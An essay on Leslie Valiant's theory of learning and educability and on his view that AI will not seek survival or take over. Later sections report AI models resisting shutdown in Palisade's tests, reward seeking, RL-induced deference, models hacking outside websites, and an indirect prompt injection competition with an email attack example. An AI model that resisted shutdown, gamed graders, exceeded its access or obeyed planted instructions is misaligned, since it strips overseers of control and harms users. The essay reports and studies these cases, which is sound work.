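# Leslie Valiant on which AI fears are warranted and how machines can be kept safe

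## Valiant's theory of learning and educability

Leslie Valiant is a computer scientist at Harvard University who founded the mathematical theory of learning from examples, the process that present-day artificial intelligence (AI) relies on. He thinks people fear the wrong thing about AI. He worries about misuse, accidents, the choice of what to teach machines, and the difficulty of telling true beliefs from false ones, but not about machines seizing power for themselves. He bases these opinions on an account of what learning is and what minds do with it, which he has worked on for four decades.

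Valiant earned his doctorate at Warwick and joined Harvard in 1982. Two years later he published "A Theory of the Learnable". In *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, Servedio (2025) credits the paper with changing the course of several scientific disciplines. Valiant won the 2010 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. In his 2013 book *Probably Approximately Correct*, he applied the theory to biological evolution, with survival taking the place of a teacher. In *The Importance of Being Educable* (2024), he asked which mental capability let humans build a civilization.

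### Learning from examples

Generalising from past cases to new ones raises an old philosophical problem, because nothing guarantees that the next case will resemble the earlier ones. In 1984, Valiant answered by specifying exactly how much success a learner can expect. Suppose that examples arrive at random from a source the learner knows nothing about, and that a hidden rule labels each one yes or no. The learner studies them and produces its own rule. It has learned if its rule is probably approximately correct (PAC). "Approximately correct" means that the rule errs on at most a small fraction ε of new cases from the same source. "Probably" means that the learner produces such a rule with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is also small.

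Both allowances are necessary. Some error must remain because no practical number of examples will expose every rare exception, and an unlucky learner may see a very unrepresentative sample. Valiant also required the computation to be feasible, which in his field means that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. As Servedio notes, others had studied learning before 1984, some through statistics and some through the theory of computability. Valiant's new contribution was to insist that statistics and the amount of computation were both central.

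When the learner chooses from a finite set of candidate rules, a short formula gives a sufficient number of examples:

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here m is the number of examples, H is the set of candidate rules, |H| is the number of rules in H, and ln is the natural logarithm. The hidden rule must be in H. If the learner sees m examples and picks any candidate that agrees with all of them, that candidate is probably approximately correct.

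In the proof, a rule is bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with all of m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that at least one agrees with all m examples is below |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

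Suppose a mushroom picker describes each mushroom by 20 yes/no features, such as white gills, a ring on the stem or a smell of aniseed, and knows that the edible ones follow an AND-rule, a list of conditions that must all hold. The rule may require, forbid or ignore each feature, so there are 3^20 candidates, about 3.5 billion, and ln|H| is 21.97. If ε is 0.05, one mistake in twenty, and δ is 0.01, then ln(1/δ) is 4.61. The sum of the two logarithms, 26.58, divided by 0.05 is about 531.5, so 532 labelled mushrooms are enough, far fewer than the roughly one million different mushrooms that 20 features can describe.

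The picker also doesn't have to try 3.5 billion rules. Servedio describes an elimination method that refines one in the 1984 paper. The picker starts with a list of 40 conditions that no mushroom could meet, because every feature is both required and forbidden. For each edible mushroom, the picker strikes out every condition that the mushroom violates. The first edible mushroom removes 20. The conditions of the true rule always survive because every edible mushroom meets them, so the remaining list agrees with all the examples.

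Under the formula, increasing confidence by cutting δ from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand adds only about 92 examples. Increasing accuracy takes more, since halving ε doubles the number needed. Going from 20 features to 40 squares the number of candidate rules but raises the requirement only to 971 examples.

The guarantee has two limits. First, it covers only new cases from the same source as the old ones. Servedio gives the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. Second, for richer kinds of rule, there may be no feasible way to compute a good answer, even when a modest number of examples is enough to determine it. Valiant told the physicist Sean Carroll, in *Leslie Valiant on Learning and Educability in Computers and People*, that cryptography is "the flip side of learning", since a good cipher is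 a function that an eavesdropper cannot learn from any practical number of intercepted messages.

Valiant thinks his theory of learning applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and test them on text they have not seen. He regards their fluency as a success of the theory on a huge scale, though its guarantee holds on average and is weak for any single answer.

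### The three pillars of educability

A learned rule of this sort does only one job, such as labeling a mushroom as edible. Since the 1990s Valiant has looked for ways to build on single learned rules, and he calls the larger capability he arrived at educability. It has three pillars. The first is learning from examples. The second is taking in explicit instruction, where somebody states a theory or procedure once and the hearer can then use it. The third is chaining, or applying several pieces of knowledge in sequence to reach a conclusion that none of them gives alone. Cummins, in a review of *The Importance of Being Educable*, quotes the book's requirement that a person apply knowledge from experience and instruction "in an integrated way".

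In the Carroll interview, Valiant illustrates chaining with the example of planning how to go to dinner. With some details filled in, the same example covers all three pillars. Ana wants to eat with a colleague on Friday. She has learned from dozens of Fridays that the Italian place by the office fills up by seven. Her colleague mentions on the phone that he has coeliac disease and cannot eat wheat. Ana had never heard of the condition before, but that one sentence is enough for her to take it into account. She then thinks through the evening. If they arrive at half past seven, the Italian place will be full, so they will cross the road to the noodle bar, where nearly everything contains wheat. She therefore books the Italian place for six and asks about gluten-free pasta.

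Valiant calls the place where this rehearsal happens the Mind's Eye. In *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026), he compares it to human working memory. It holds a "scene", which is a handful of items with the relations between them made explicit. Ana's scene contains two people, two restaurants and an hour, with relations such as "is full at" and "cannot eat". In Valiant's own example, Bob insults Joe, and Sue likes Joe. Suppose a system has learned that people take revenge on whoever insults someone they like. Because the rule uses roles rather than names, the system can match it to this scene and add the prediction that Sue will take revenge on Bob. The enlarged scene may then trigger another rule. Most rules learned from experience are only mostly right, so errors can build up along such a chain. Valiant has designed a system called Robust Logic that bounds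 these errors.

Valiant proposes that humans are set apart by the combination of the pillars, together with how much they can absorb by instruction. He does not say that any one pillar is unique to humans. Simple animals learn from experience and chain what they have learned, and apes can copy a fairly long demonstration. In the podcast *Leslie Valiant*, he told Guy Kawasaki that a student can sit through thirty lectures on quantum mechanics and then do things that took other people decades of experiment to work out. He presents his proposal as a conjecture, writing in *Why Education Should Be Humanity's Central Focus*, his summary of the book, that he "hypothesize[s]" that educability is the distinguishing trait.

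Cummins doubts that the scheme fits much of what people call education. He grants that a student who reads Plato's *Republic* under a good teacher has received instruction, but he questions what it would mean to apply it, since ideas of that kind, unlike a crow's tool or a rocket, have no practical test. He seems to take "apply" more narrowly than Valiant, who counts theories of politics among the things people absorb by instruction and then use. Someone who judges a new law by Plato's standards is chaining. Cummins's point about testing is stronger. People can absorb and use a theory of politics without anybody finding out whether it is true, and the definition of educability allows this.

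### Why not "intelligence"?

Valiant prefers the term "educability" to "intelligence" because, he says, no one can define intelligence. He told Kawasaki about a survey in which twenty-four experts on the subject gave somewhat different answers. He also cites the American SAT, whose "A" once stood for "aptitude" and now officially stands for nothing. By his account, early psychologists noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and they called whatever explained the correlation intelligence. On unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 541* he called this "a purely statistical notion" and said that calling someone intelligent is "almost like name-calling".

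Valiant thinks AI made little progress while it aimed at intelligence, because the word gave researchers no definite goal, and advanced once they took up learning from examples, where anyone can check whether a program has succeeded. He sees the same defect in Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell it from a person, because it doesn't specify what to build. In the Harvard Gazette's *When we say 'smart,' what do we mean?* (2024), he suggested that the term "intelligence" had reached its expiration date "both for humans and machines". By that reasoning, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for a machine that matches people at every kind of mental task, has the same problem because it relies on the same undefined word.

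A defender of intelligence tests could answer that a statistical notion can still be useful, and Valiant admits that the tests correlate with things colleges care about. Educability, by contrast, has a definition but had no test in 2024, and Valiant told Kawasaki that there had been no studies of it. He says a test should give people an hour of material that is new to all of them and measure how much they have gained by the end.

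### Are today's machines educable?

In 2024 Valiant told Kawasaki that ChatGPT meets only one of the three requirements for educability, learning from examples. He was more careful with Carroll, saying that developers train language models to predict text and that people who credit them with reasoning as well are relying on intuition. Such abilities might have appeared "by luck", he said, but nobody had proved it and he thought it unlikely. In *What Does It Really Mean to Learn?*, a New Yorker essay on the book, Rothman reports another of Valiant's reasons, that the systems stop improving once their training ends, however much new information they take in.

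The book uses the example of a doctor to show what AI lacks. An AI trained on a million cases of a disease may predict its course far better than any physician who has seen a thousand. Valiant argues that people also go to doctors for something else, which Rothman identifies as educability, the capacity to apply knowledge picked up years apart and for other purposes.

By late 2026 the flat "no" is hard to maintain, partly because models can follow instructions. Scientific American reported in 2026 that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released the written prompt that led one of its models to a mathematical proof. The prompt included directions to divide the work among as many as 64 agents running in parallel, and the model carried them out. One could object that the model's general skill at following directions comes from training on vast numbers of examples, which belongs to the first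 pillar rather than to instruction. But Valiant's criterion in the 2026 paper is that a learner should understand the particular instruction without needing "thousands of other similar instructions for disambiguation", and the model met it. Rothman's point about lasting change is a better objection. A model can use a prompt for the task at hand, but reading it doesn't change the trained network, whereas a student who has sat through thirty lectures retains what they learned.

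The strongest evidence that AI models can chain comes from mathematics. In November 2026 OpenAI released solutions to what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization. One of them concerns polyhedra, which are flat-faced shapes like the cube but can have many dimensions, and asks how many edges one must walk along, at worst, to get from one corner to another. Warren Hirsch originally guessed at most n − d for a polyhedron with n faces in d dimensions, but in 2010 Francisco Santos found an example that needs about five per cent more. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that some polynomial in n and d always bounds the number of edges, remained open until the AI disproved it. The proof passed Lean, a program that checks every step of an argument mechanically. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False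 and Other Big News*, writes of major AI-driven results "in all areas of mathematics". Earlier in 2026 an OpenAI model had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluids can break down, with speeds that become infinite, and Scientific American reported that Lean had certified this proof too. A long proof is a chain of inferences, and one wrong step invalidates it, so these results show that the models can chain, whatever they were trained to do.

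Valiant's position had moved by May 2026, half a year before the Hirsch result. In his paper from that month, he grants that chatbots often produce output "apparently consistent with correct reasoning", but objects that they do so unreliably. He also argues that nothing in how developers build them justifies trusting the content of what they write, as opposed to its fluency. He writes that large language models generalise well, and that generalisation is one of three pillars.

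The mathematical record gives this complaint some support. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of papers that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced by early October, marks which results come with a Lean proof. Many do not, and the catalogue repeats OpenAI's warning that some of those "could have issues". A Lean certificate confirms that one finished proof is correct, but it doesn't measure how often the model makes mistakes when its work is unchecked. Mathematics also suits chaining unusually well, because a proof starts from premises that everyone accepts and each step either follows or does not. Valiant's third pillar was always about chaining rules that experience has shown to be right most of the time, such as Ana's about restaurants on Fridays or a doctor's about a pain in the side.

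By Valiant's definition, the machines of late 2026 are partly educable. They learn from examples on a scale no person can match. They learn well from instruction within a task, but the trained network does not retain what they were taught. They are excellent at chaining pieces of knowledge together when a checker can confirm the result, but there is no comparable assurance when it cannot. This roughly matches his prediction in the Harvard Gazette, where he said that the systems of the time were "not designed to be educable" but that machines would become more so. His proposed one-hour test would work for a machine as well as a student, if the examiners could find material that the machine's training had not covered.

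## Why Valiant thinks machines will not seek survival or take over

Valiant expects machines to become more educable, but he doesn't expect them to start protecting themselves from us as they do. He gave his reason in his 2013 book, in a passage that the blogger Tim Tyler copied out in order to dispute it, in *Memes and the "machines only do what you tell them to" fallacy* (2015). The argument runs as follows:

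1. Living things are extremely good at surviving because they descend from ancestors that managed it for billions of years.
2. Robots have no such ancestry, and people have no reason to give them an equivalent.
3. Intelligence, even when it exceeds ours, does not by itself lead a machine to put its own survival ahead of ours.
4. So robots "will not resist being switched off" unless we put them through the "extreme survival training" that our ancestors had.

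Everyday experience partly supports Valiant. A chess program that beats every human player does nothing to stop its user from closing it. But his conclusion follows only if machines cannot come to protect themselves without a history of selection, and most of his critics think they can.

Valiant adds that we have little fear of domesticated animals and need not fear intelligent robots either. The comparison is a poor fit, since a cow's ancestors survived for as many billions of years as a wolf's. A cornered dog bites, and pigs that escape from farms do well in the woods. Breeders have made these animals tamer without removing their drive to survive, and farmers also rely on fences and on being cleverer than the livestock. The comparison does support the claim that people can live safely beside creatures that want to live, provided that people control their breeding and keep power over them.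 *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on natural selection and advanced AI, accepts a similar condition, agreeing with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could be a grave danger if they end up "going feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

### Survival as a means to other ends

Tyler objects that survival is useful for nearly any goal, so "you typically don't need to deliberately program it in." This is the argument from instrumental convergence, that capable agents with very different goals will have the same intermediate aims. Steve Omohundro set it out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with the example of a robot built only to play chess. He argued that the robot will resist being turned off unless its designers take special care, because it can't win games while it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point in *Human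 Compatible* (2019) with a robot sent for coffee, which can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off.

A small calculation shows what the argument needs. Suppose a machine gets value 1 if it finishes its task and 0 if it does not. If it leaves the off switch alone, somebody will turn it off before it finishes with probability s. Interfering with the switch would lower that probability to r, but would also reduce the expected value by c, for instance by using up time. A machine that simply maximises expected value will interfere whenever

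$$s - r > c$$

The inequality contains no term for the specific task, a fear of death or an evolutionary past. But the machine must be able to foresee the shutdown, have some way to affect it, and choose its actions by their expected effect on the task. The chess program on a laptop meets none of these conditions, because it searches over chess moves and not over things that might happen to the laptop.

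An essay published by Human Progress gives a reply close to Valiant's. It contends that instrumental convergence relies too heavily on an analogy with evolved organisms, and that properly designed AI systems have conditional goals which people control from outside. The first objection fails because nothing in the calculation is biological. The second is better. If a robot's task is to fetch coffee unless someone tells it to stop, it gains nothing by carrying on after that order, so it has no reason to protect its off switch. Omohundro would agree that careful design can achieve this. But on his account machines will put survival first unless people work to prevent it, whereas Valiant thinks people would have to "go out of our way" to make them do so.

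### Training as a form of selection

Valiant's own theory raises a second difficulty. He told Carroll that evolution is itself a learning process in which "the labeling is survival". In Quanta Magazine's *Searching for the Algorithms Underlying Life* (2016), he reasoned that one theory should explain both learning and evolution, since everything an individual knows comes from one or the other. If evolution is a kind of learning and it produced creatures that try to survive, perhaps machine learning could produce machines that do the same.

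Valiant's 2013 book treats evolution as a restricted form of PAC learning, Schrier explains in *Probably Approximately Correct by Leslie Valiant*. A population learns from its environment, but its only feedback is which individuals live and reproduce, and it can change only through processes such as mutation. Ernest Davis, in his review for SIAM News (2013), doubted that this model was useful. He questioned whether adaptation amounts to running an algorithm, especially in the earliest stages of life, and warned that small changes in how one states a learning problem can change whether it is learnable.

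Davis's doubts do not dispose of the difficulty, because others have since reached the parallel without Valiant's theory. Developers now finish training language models with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training makes the attempts that score well more probable. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a formula for how any trait of the model changes in one step of such training, and found that it was the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection:

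$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathrm{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

T is the average level of the trait across the model's outputs, s is how strongly a given output shows it, and ω is the factor by which the training step multiplies that output's probability. The last term is zero for any trait that a reader can judge from the text alone, since the same text always shows it to the same degree. That leaves the covariance, which measures how strongly the trait is associated with success. Suppose a fifth of a model's answers show some habit, and a training step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and that of the others by 0.95. The share with the habit rises from 0.20 to 0.24, and the covariance equals the increase of 0.04. This can happen even if the reward had nothing to do with the habit.

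Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking, and they produced it deliberately. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarded it only for correct answers, and put a hint from the "user" in each question. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. In runs where they were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. The researchers had never rewarded it for deferring to the user, but deferring had tended to coincide with being right.

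A drive to survive could arise in the same way. An agent usually gets no reward if it stops halfway through a long task, so training will tend to favour persistence, which might include working around whatever interrupts the task. But the same equation also gives Valiant's view some support. Natural selection acts on survival, while a developer rewards correct answers or working code. Each training run also ends when the task is over, whatever the model does, so the model gains nothing by trying to avoid that ending. Only an interruption that makes it lose the reward can create pressure to survive. A developer who notices the behaviour can also penalise it, just as a breeder can choose not to breed from a dog that bites.

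In the calculations of Soubki and colleagues, selection also can't spread a trait that never shows in any output, however useful it would be. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model could open things with a key, which usually worked, or switch to a hammer when the key failed. When switching was rare at first, reward training made it rarer, cutting the small probability the model gave the hammer by between a quarter and a half. In runs where switching did become common, however, the model learned a general rule to try the other tool, and applied it even in situations where it had almost never tried the hammer before.

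How common a behaviour is at the start therefore matters a great deal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) forecast how training would change its model by multiplying how often a behaviour appeared beforehand by how much better than average it scored. Survival-seeking is unlikely to start at zero, because language models first learn to predict human writing, which is full of people, and fictional machines like HAL, who don't want to die. Valiant is right that no machine has our ancestry, but a model trained on our writing has picked up much of what that ancestry left in us.

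Selection also continues after training. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that a customer gives the next job to the AI agent that completed the last one, and a platform cuts off an agent that breaks a rule. This is closer to breeding than to natural selection, since people still do the choosing. It favors whatever keeps an agent in use, which may be good work or only the appearance of it.

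Some researchers worry more about models that come to pursue reward for its own sake than about survival itself. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work on every task. Working out what the grader scores highly and producing it is one such strategy, whereas a trick suited to one kind of task helps only there. *Physics of RL* finds the same tendency in a toy mathematical model. The argument about the off switch would apply to a model that pursued reward in this way, since it can collect no reward while it is off.

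The evidence that this happens in real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that later training versions of OpenAI's o3 model sided more often with what they believed their grader wanted, against the wishes of users or developers. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, a model whose makers publish versions from before and after reward training, and did not find it. The pressure is real, but how much of it becomes a lasting aim seems to depend on the model and its training.

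### Shutdown tests

Valiant's claim that machines will not resist being switched off is specific enough to test. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for another. The instructions told the models to allow this. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. When the researchers left out the instruction to allow it, all three did so more often. Two models that had always complied with the instruction also prevented the shutdown when it was left out, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3 of 100 runs and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9.

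In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a simpler explanation than a will to live. The models had conflicting orders to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop them finishing. When the researchers told the models explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

Palisade's researchers followed up in September 2025 with more models and more versions of the instructions. Some models still interfered when the instructions plainly forbade it, in as many as 97% of runs. The rate depended heavily on the prompt's wording, including how strongly it suggested that the model's survival was at stake.

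Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result is good evidence against a survival instinct, at least in the models they tested. But it isn't enough to defend Valiant's sentence, because some of these models resisted being switched off although nobody had put them through anything like extreme survival training. Tyler and Omohundro's prediction doesn't depend on an instinct, and a model that blocks a shutdown to finish its sums is doing what they predicted. Valiant could reasonably make a weaker claim, that the behaviour is shallow and clear instructions often remove it. Even that was not true of every model in 2025, and a toy task with nothing at stake can't show what a much more capable system would do with a goal it had pursued for weeks.

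### The singularity

The fear of a takeover is often tied to the idea of a singularity, a point at which machines improve so much and so fast that people can no longer understand or direct them. Valiant told Carroll that arguments for a singularity usually rest on "some sort of mysticism", in which machines become superintelligent in a way nobody understands and then take over. He expects machines to get better at things we understand, such as learning, reasoning and taking in theories, and he believes that human minds use the same processes. His complaint that "intelligence" has no definition is related, because it is easy to imagine an undefined quantity growing without limit.

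The main argument for the singularity is not mystical, though some talk about it is. The mathematician I. J. Good observed in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than us at all such tasks could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Every step in that loop could consist of ordinary learning and reasoning. Whether the loop speeds up depends on research productivity, and by late 2026 AI companies had some information to report about that.

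In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But at the end of November, one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements may be compatible, since research gets harder as it advances and the lab may need AI's help to keep up its old pace. Neither describes runaway improvement, but they do show that AI has begun to help build better AI, as Good described, through the ordinary work of writing code and running experiments.

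### What it means to understand a machine

Valiant's argument depends less on speed than on our understanding of machines. In 2016 he told Quanta Magazine that we will understand the intelligence in machines "in the same way we understand the physics of explosives", well enough that in general they cause no unintended damage. In the same answer he conceded that a system that learns from its environment may, in some environments, behave harmfully in ways nobody could foresee.

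Valiant's concession is larger than he made it sound. Physics can predict what a particular explosive charge will do, but learning theory predicts only how often a trained model will be wrong on cases like those it has seen, not what rule it has learned. The mushroom picker's rule is a short list of conditions that anyone can read, whereas a large language model's is spread over billions of numbers. A real opportunity to escape supervision is also very unlikely to be among the cases a model trained on, so the PAC guarantee does not cover it. Two models could do equally well throughout training and behave quite differently when such an opportunity came, and Valiant's theory gives no way to tell them apart beforehand.

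Researchers have tried to close the gap by looking inside trained networks. Smith and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), report that their team at Google DeepMind has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards work that directly helps with specific safety problems. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarises a more hopeful essay by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who audited a model with 32 billion parameters and judged that about 90% of its neurons had one main function. His conclusion is still a working hypothesis, but if it holds up, understanding a whole network may be much more practical than most people assumed, and Valiant's comparison with explosives would be more convincing.

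### Whether a takeover needs our permission

Valiant's final safeguard is for people to keep control, which doesn't require understanding every model. He told Carroll that the fear of machines taking over "without us letting them take over" is misplaced. He told Kawasaki that control is separate from other capabilities, so a machine may be extremely able and still control nothing. He said it would be absurd to hand control to a machine when we aren't sure what it will do to us.

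The separation is fair, and discussions of superintelligence often skip it. But the claim depends on what "letting" covers. The newsletter writer Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, recounts how OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that models in internal security tests had hacked outside websites on several occasions. Some observers blamed careless security, and others thought the models were beginning to escape their makers' control. Nobody decided to let the models attack those sites under either explanation. If "letting" includes carelessness, then Valiant is almost certainly right that no takeover can happen unless we let it, but this is little comfort, because people are often careless. If he means deliberately granting control, the incidents show that a model can get access nobody meant to give it, though they fall very far short of a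 takeover. Valiant's remark to Kawasaki that giving control away would be absurd is advice about what people should do, and companies that profit from handing work to machines may not follow it.

Other Turing Award winners disagree with Valiant. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 award for his work on neural networks, has argued since leaving Google in 2023 that a system able to set its own sub-goals will soon learn that more control helps with almost all of them. He also asks how many examples anyone knows of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Valiant's comparison with domesticated animals doesn't answer him, because humans are more intelligent than the animals they control.

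Yoshua Bengio, who shared that prize, has warned for several years that superintelligent systems could threaten humanity, particularly through self-preservation and deception. By January 2026 he was more hopeful, saying that his new research had improved his outlook "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026). He thinks that researchers may have found a way to build machines without dangerous aims of their own, but that someone has to build them that way. Valiant, by contrast, thinks that machines will lack such aims unless someone puts them in, though the 2025 shutdown tests are evidence against this.

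## The dangers Valiant accepts: misuse, error and false beliefs

When Kawasaki asked Valiant whether mankind or artificial intelligence is the greater threat to mankind's survival, he answered "Mankind." He added that people can obviously misuse AI or have accidents with it, as they can with chemistry or nuclear weapons, but that he sees nothing in its nature that sets it apart from other powerful technologies. The two threats overlap, however, since a person who uses AI to attack a hospital's computers is an example of both. One can therefore accept Valiant's ranking and still think that AI makes mankind considerably more dangerous to itself.

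### Misuse

AI is now closer to chemistry than to nuclear weapons, since anyone can download a capable model. Nuclear weapons need material that is rare and hard to make, and only a few governments have them, whereas chemistry is everywhere and the same plant can supply fertiliser or explosives. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that in November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The attackers use software frameworks that let AI models search for weaknesses in a computer system and exploit them. These frameworks were meant for red teaming, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Criminals combine them with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. One framework,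 Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that state-sponsored groups use it too.

Most of this fits Valiant's view. People are behind the attacks, none of the weaknesses they exploit is new, and the NCSC says that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. AI has changed the speed, cost and persistence of attacks. An attacker can now find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. The comparison with chemistry understates this change, because a chemist needs fresh materials for every batch, while a program that has broken into one system can try a thousand more at little extra cost. For now the attacks are noisy and so easy to detect. But David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are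 not yet reliable enough.

### Errors in a single case

Accidents can happen even when everyone means well, because a PAC guarantee limits only a learned rule's average error. Valiant told Carroll that for any single case "the promise is very weak".

Suppose a phone app judges a million wild mushrooms and is right 99.9% of the time. It makes 1,000 errors, and the guarantee doesn't require them to fall evenly. If 1,000 of the mushrooms are death caps, the app could call every one of them edible and still be 99.9% accurate. In general, if the overall error rate is at most ε and some group makes up a share p of the cases, all the guarantee implies for that group is

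$$\text{error rate within the group} \le \min\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{p}\right)$$

For the death caps, ε and p are both 0.001, so the limit is 1 and the guarantee offers no protection. Lowering the limit to one in twenty would require an ε of 0.00005. The mushroom picker in the earlier example needed 532 labelled mushrooms for an overall error rate of one in twenty, and by the same formula would now need about 532,000. A random collection of that size would contain about 532 death caps, the same number that someone studying only death caps would need. Anyone who knew about death caps could deliberately collect 532 of them instead, but this isn't possible for a rare group that nobody has thought of.

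Under the PAC definition, rejecting an edible mushroom and accepting a deadly one also count as one error each. If the true rule is an AND-rule, the picker's elimination method happens to avoid the deadly error. It keeps every condition that the examples have not ruled out, so it may reject a good mushroom but won't accept a bad one. Most learning methods make both kinds of mistake.

Valiant concludes that anyone who uses AI where safety is at stake should be very careful. He also told Kawasaki that nobody should take a chatbot's advice on an important decision, which is harder to defend as a general rule. A doctor's record is an average too, and a patient who must choose between a doctor and a chatbot does better with whichever is wrong less often about similar patients. But a good overall record is poor evidence of accuracy for an unusual patient, and people often don't know that they are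 unusual.

### Choosing and checking beliefs

The formula assumes that the labels are true. If the person who labelled the mushrooms was lying, more examples will only reinforce the wrong rule, so the learner needs some judgement about which examples are genuine. Instruction is even riskier, because a single sentence can change what the hearer does, and the definition of educability doesn't include an ability to check whether the sentence is true. Valiant (2024), in *The Parameters of Educability*, calls this "a fundamental vulnerability for any educable entity". A student of quantum mechanics has little chance to repeat the experiments behind the lectures. Valiant doesn't regard the vulnerability as a mere oversight of evolution, because some of it is unavoidable. For example, nobody can be completely certain about an event that supposedly happened centuries ago.

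People rely on what Valiant calls belief choice, accepting or rejecting a claim based on its source or its fit with what they already believe. They trust teachers, opinion leaders, their own social group and figures of authority. Valiant recalls Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which a majority of volunteers kept giving a stranger what they thought were increasingly painful electric shocks because the experimenter told them to. People who judge a claim by its content tend to resist whatever contradicts their existing beliefs. One explanation Valiant cites for why people reject well-supported science is that the theories are counterintuitive.

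Children have the same problem. Valiant describes an experiment in which two adults give a child different names for an unfamiliar object. Up to the age of three, children believe the adult they know better, even if that adult has previously misnamed familiar objects. By five, they prefer a relative stranger who has been more accurate. Between two strangers with similar records, they tend to believe the one culturally closer to them, for instance in accent.

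The five-year-old's policy of checking people where possible, and trusting the reliable ones where it isn't, is a good one. In effect, the child is learning from examples which adults to believe, and this works only if the new cases resemble the old. It can fail with a swindler, who can be right about small things for months before lying about a large one.

The alternative is belief verification, which tests the claim itself against the world. A person can compare the claim with remembered examples, look for new ones, or do an experiment. They can also combine it with other knowledge to derive something testable. Suppose a neighbour tells Ana, from the earlier restaurant example, that the noodle bar closes on public holidays. She doesn't remember a sign that contradicts this, but she knows that Good Friday is a public holiday and remembers eating there on Good Friday, so the claim is false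 or at least has exceptions.

Ana tested the claim against her memory of an event, which matters more than whether the claim fitted her opinions. A conspiracy theory can be perfectly consistent, so someone who already believes most of it will find that the rest fits very well. Checking the theory against events exposes it, but that takes time and is often impossible, which is why people rely so heavily on belief choice.

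### Machines that read the open web

In the same 2024 paper Valiant wrote that AI systems were "generally not standalone", meaning that people decided for them which outside information should change their behaviour, by curating the training examples. This was a fair description of a chatbot that answered from its training alone, but not of the AI agents of 2026, which read web pages, emails and files as they work and act on what they find. An agent receives this material as text, just as it receives its user's instructions, so it can mistake a sentence planted in an email for an order. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

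Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition with prizes to measure how often indirect prompt injection works, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages, and text planted in a marketing email gets it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its reply gave the user no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

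These rates are higher than one would expect in ordinary use, because the participants could see the agent's whole conversation before writing their attacks. But an average is again a poor guide to safety. A failure rate of one in 200 would be excellent if emails arrived at random, but an attacker can try 200 versions and send everybody the one that works.

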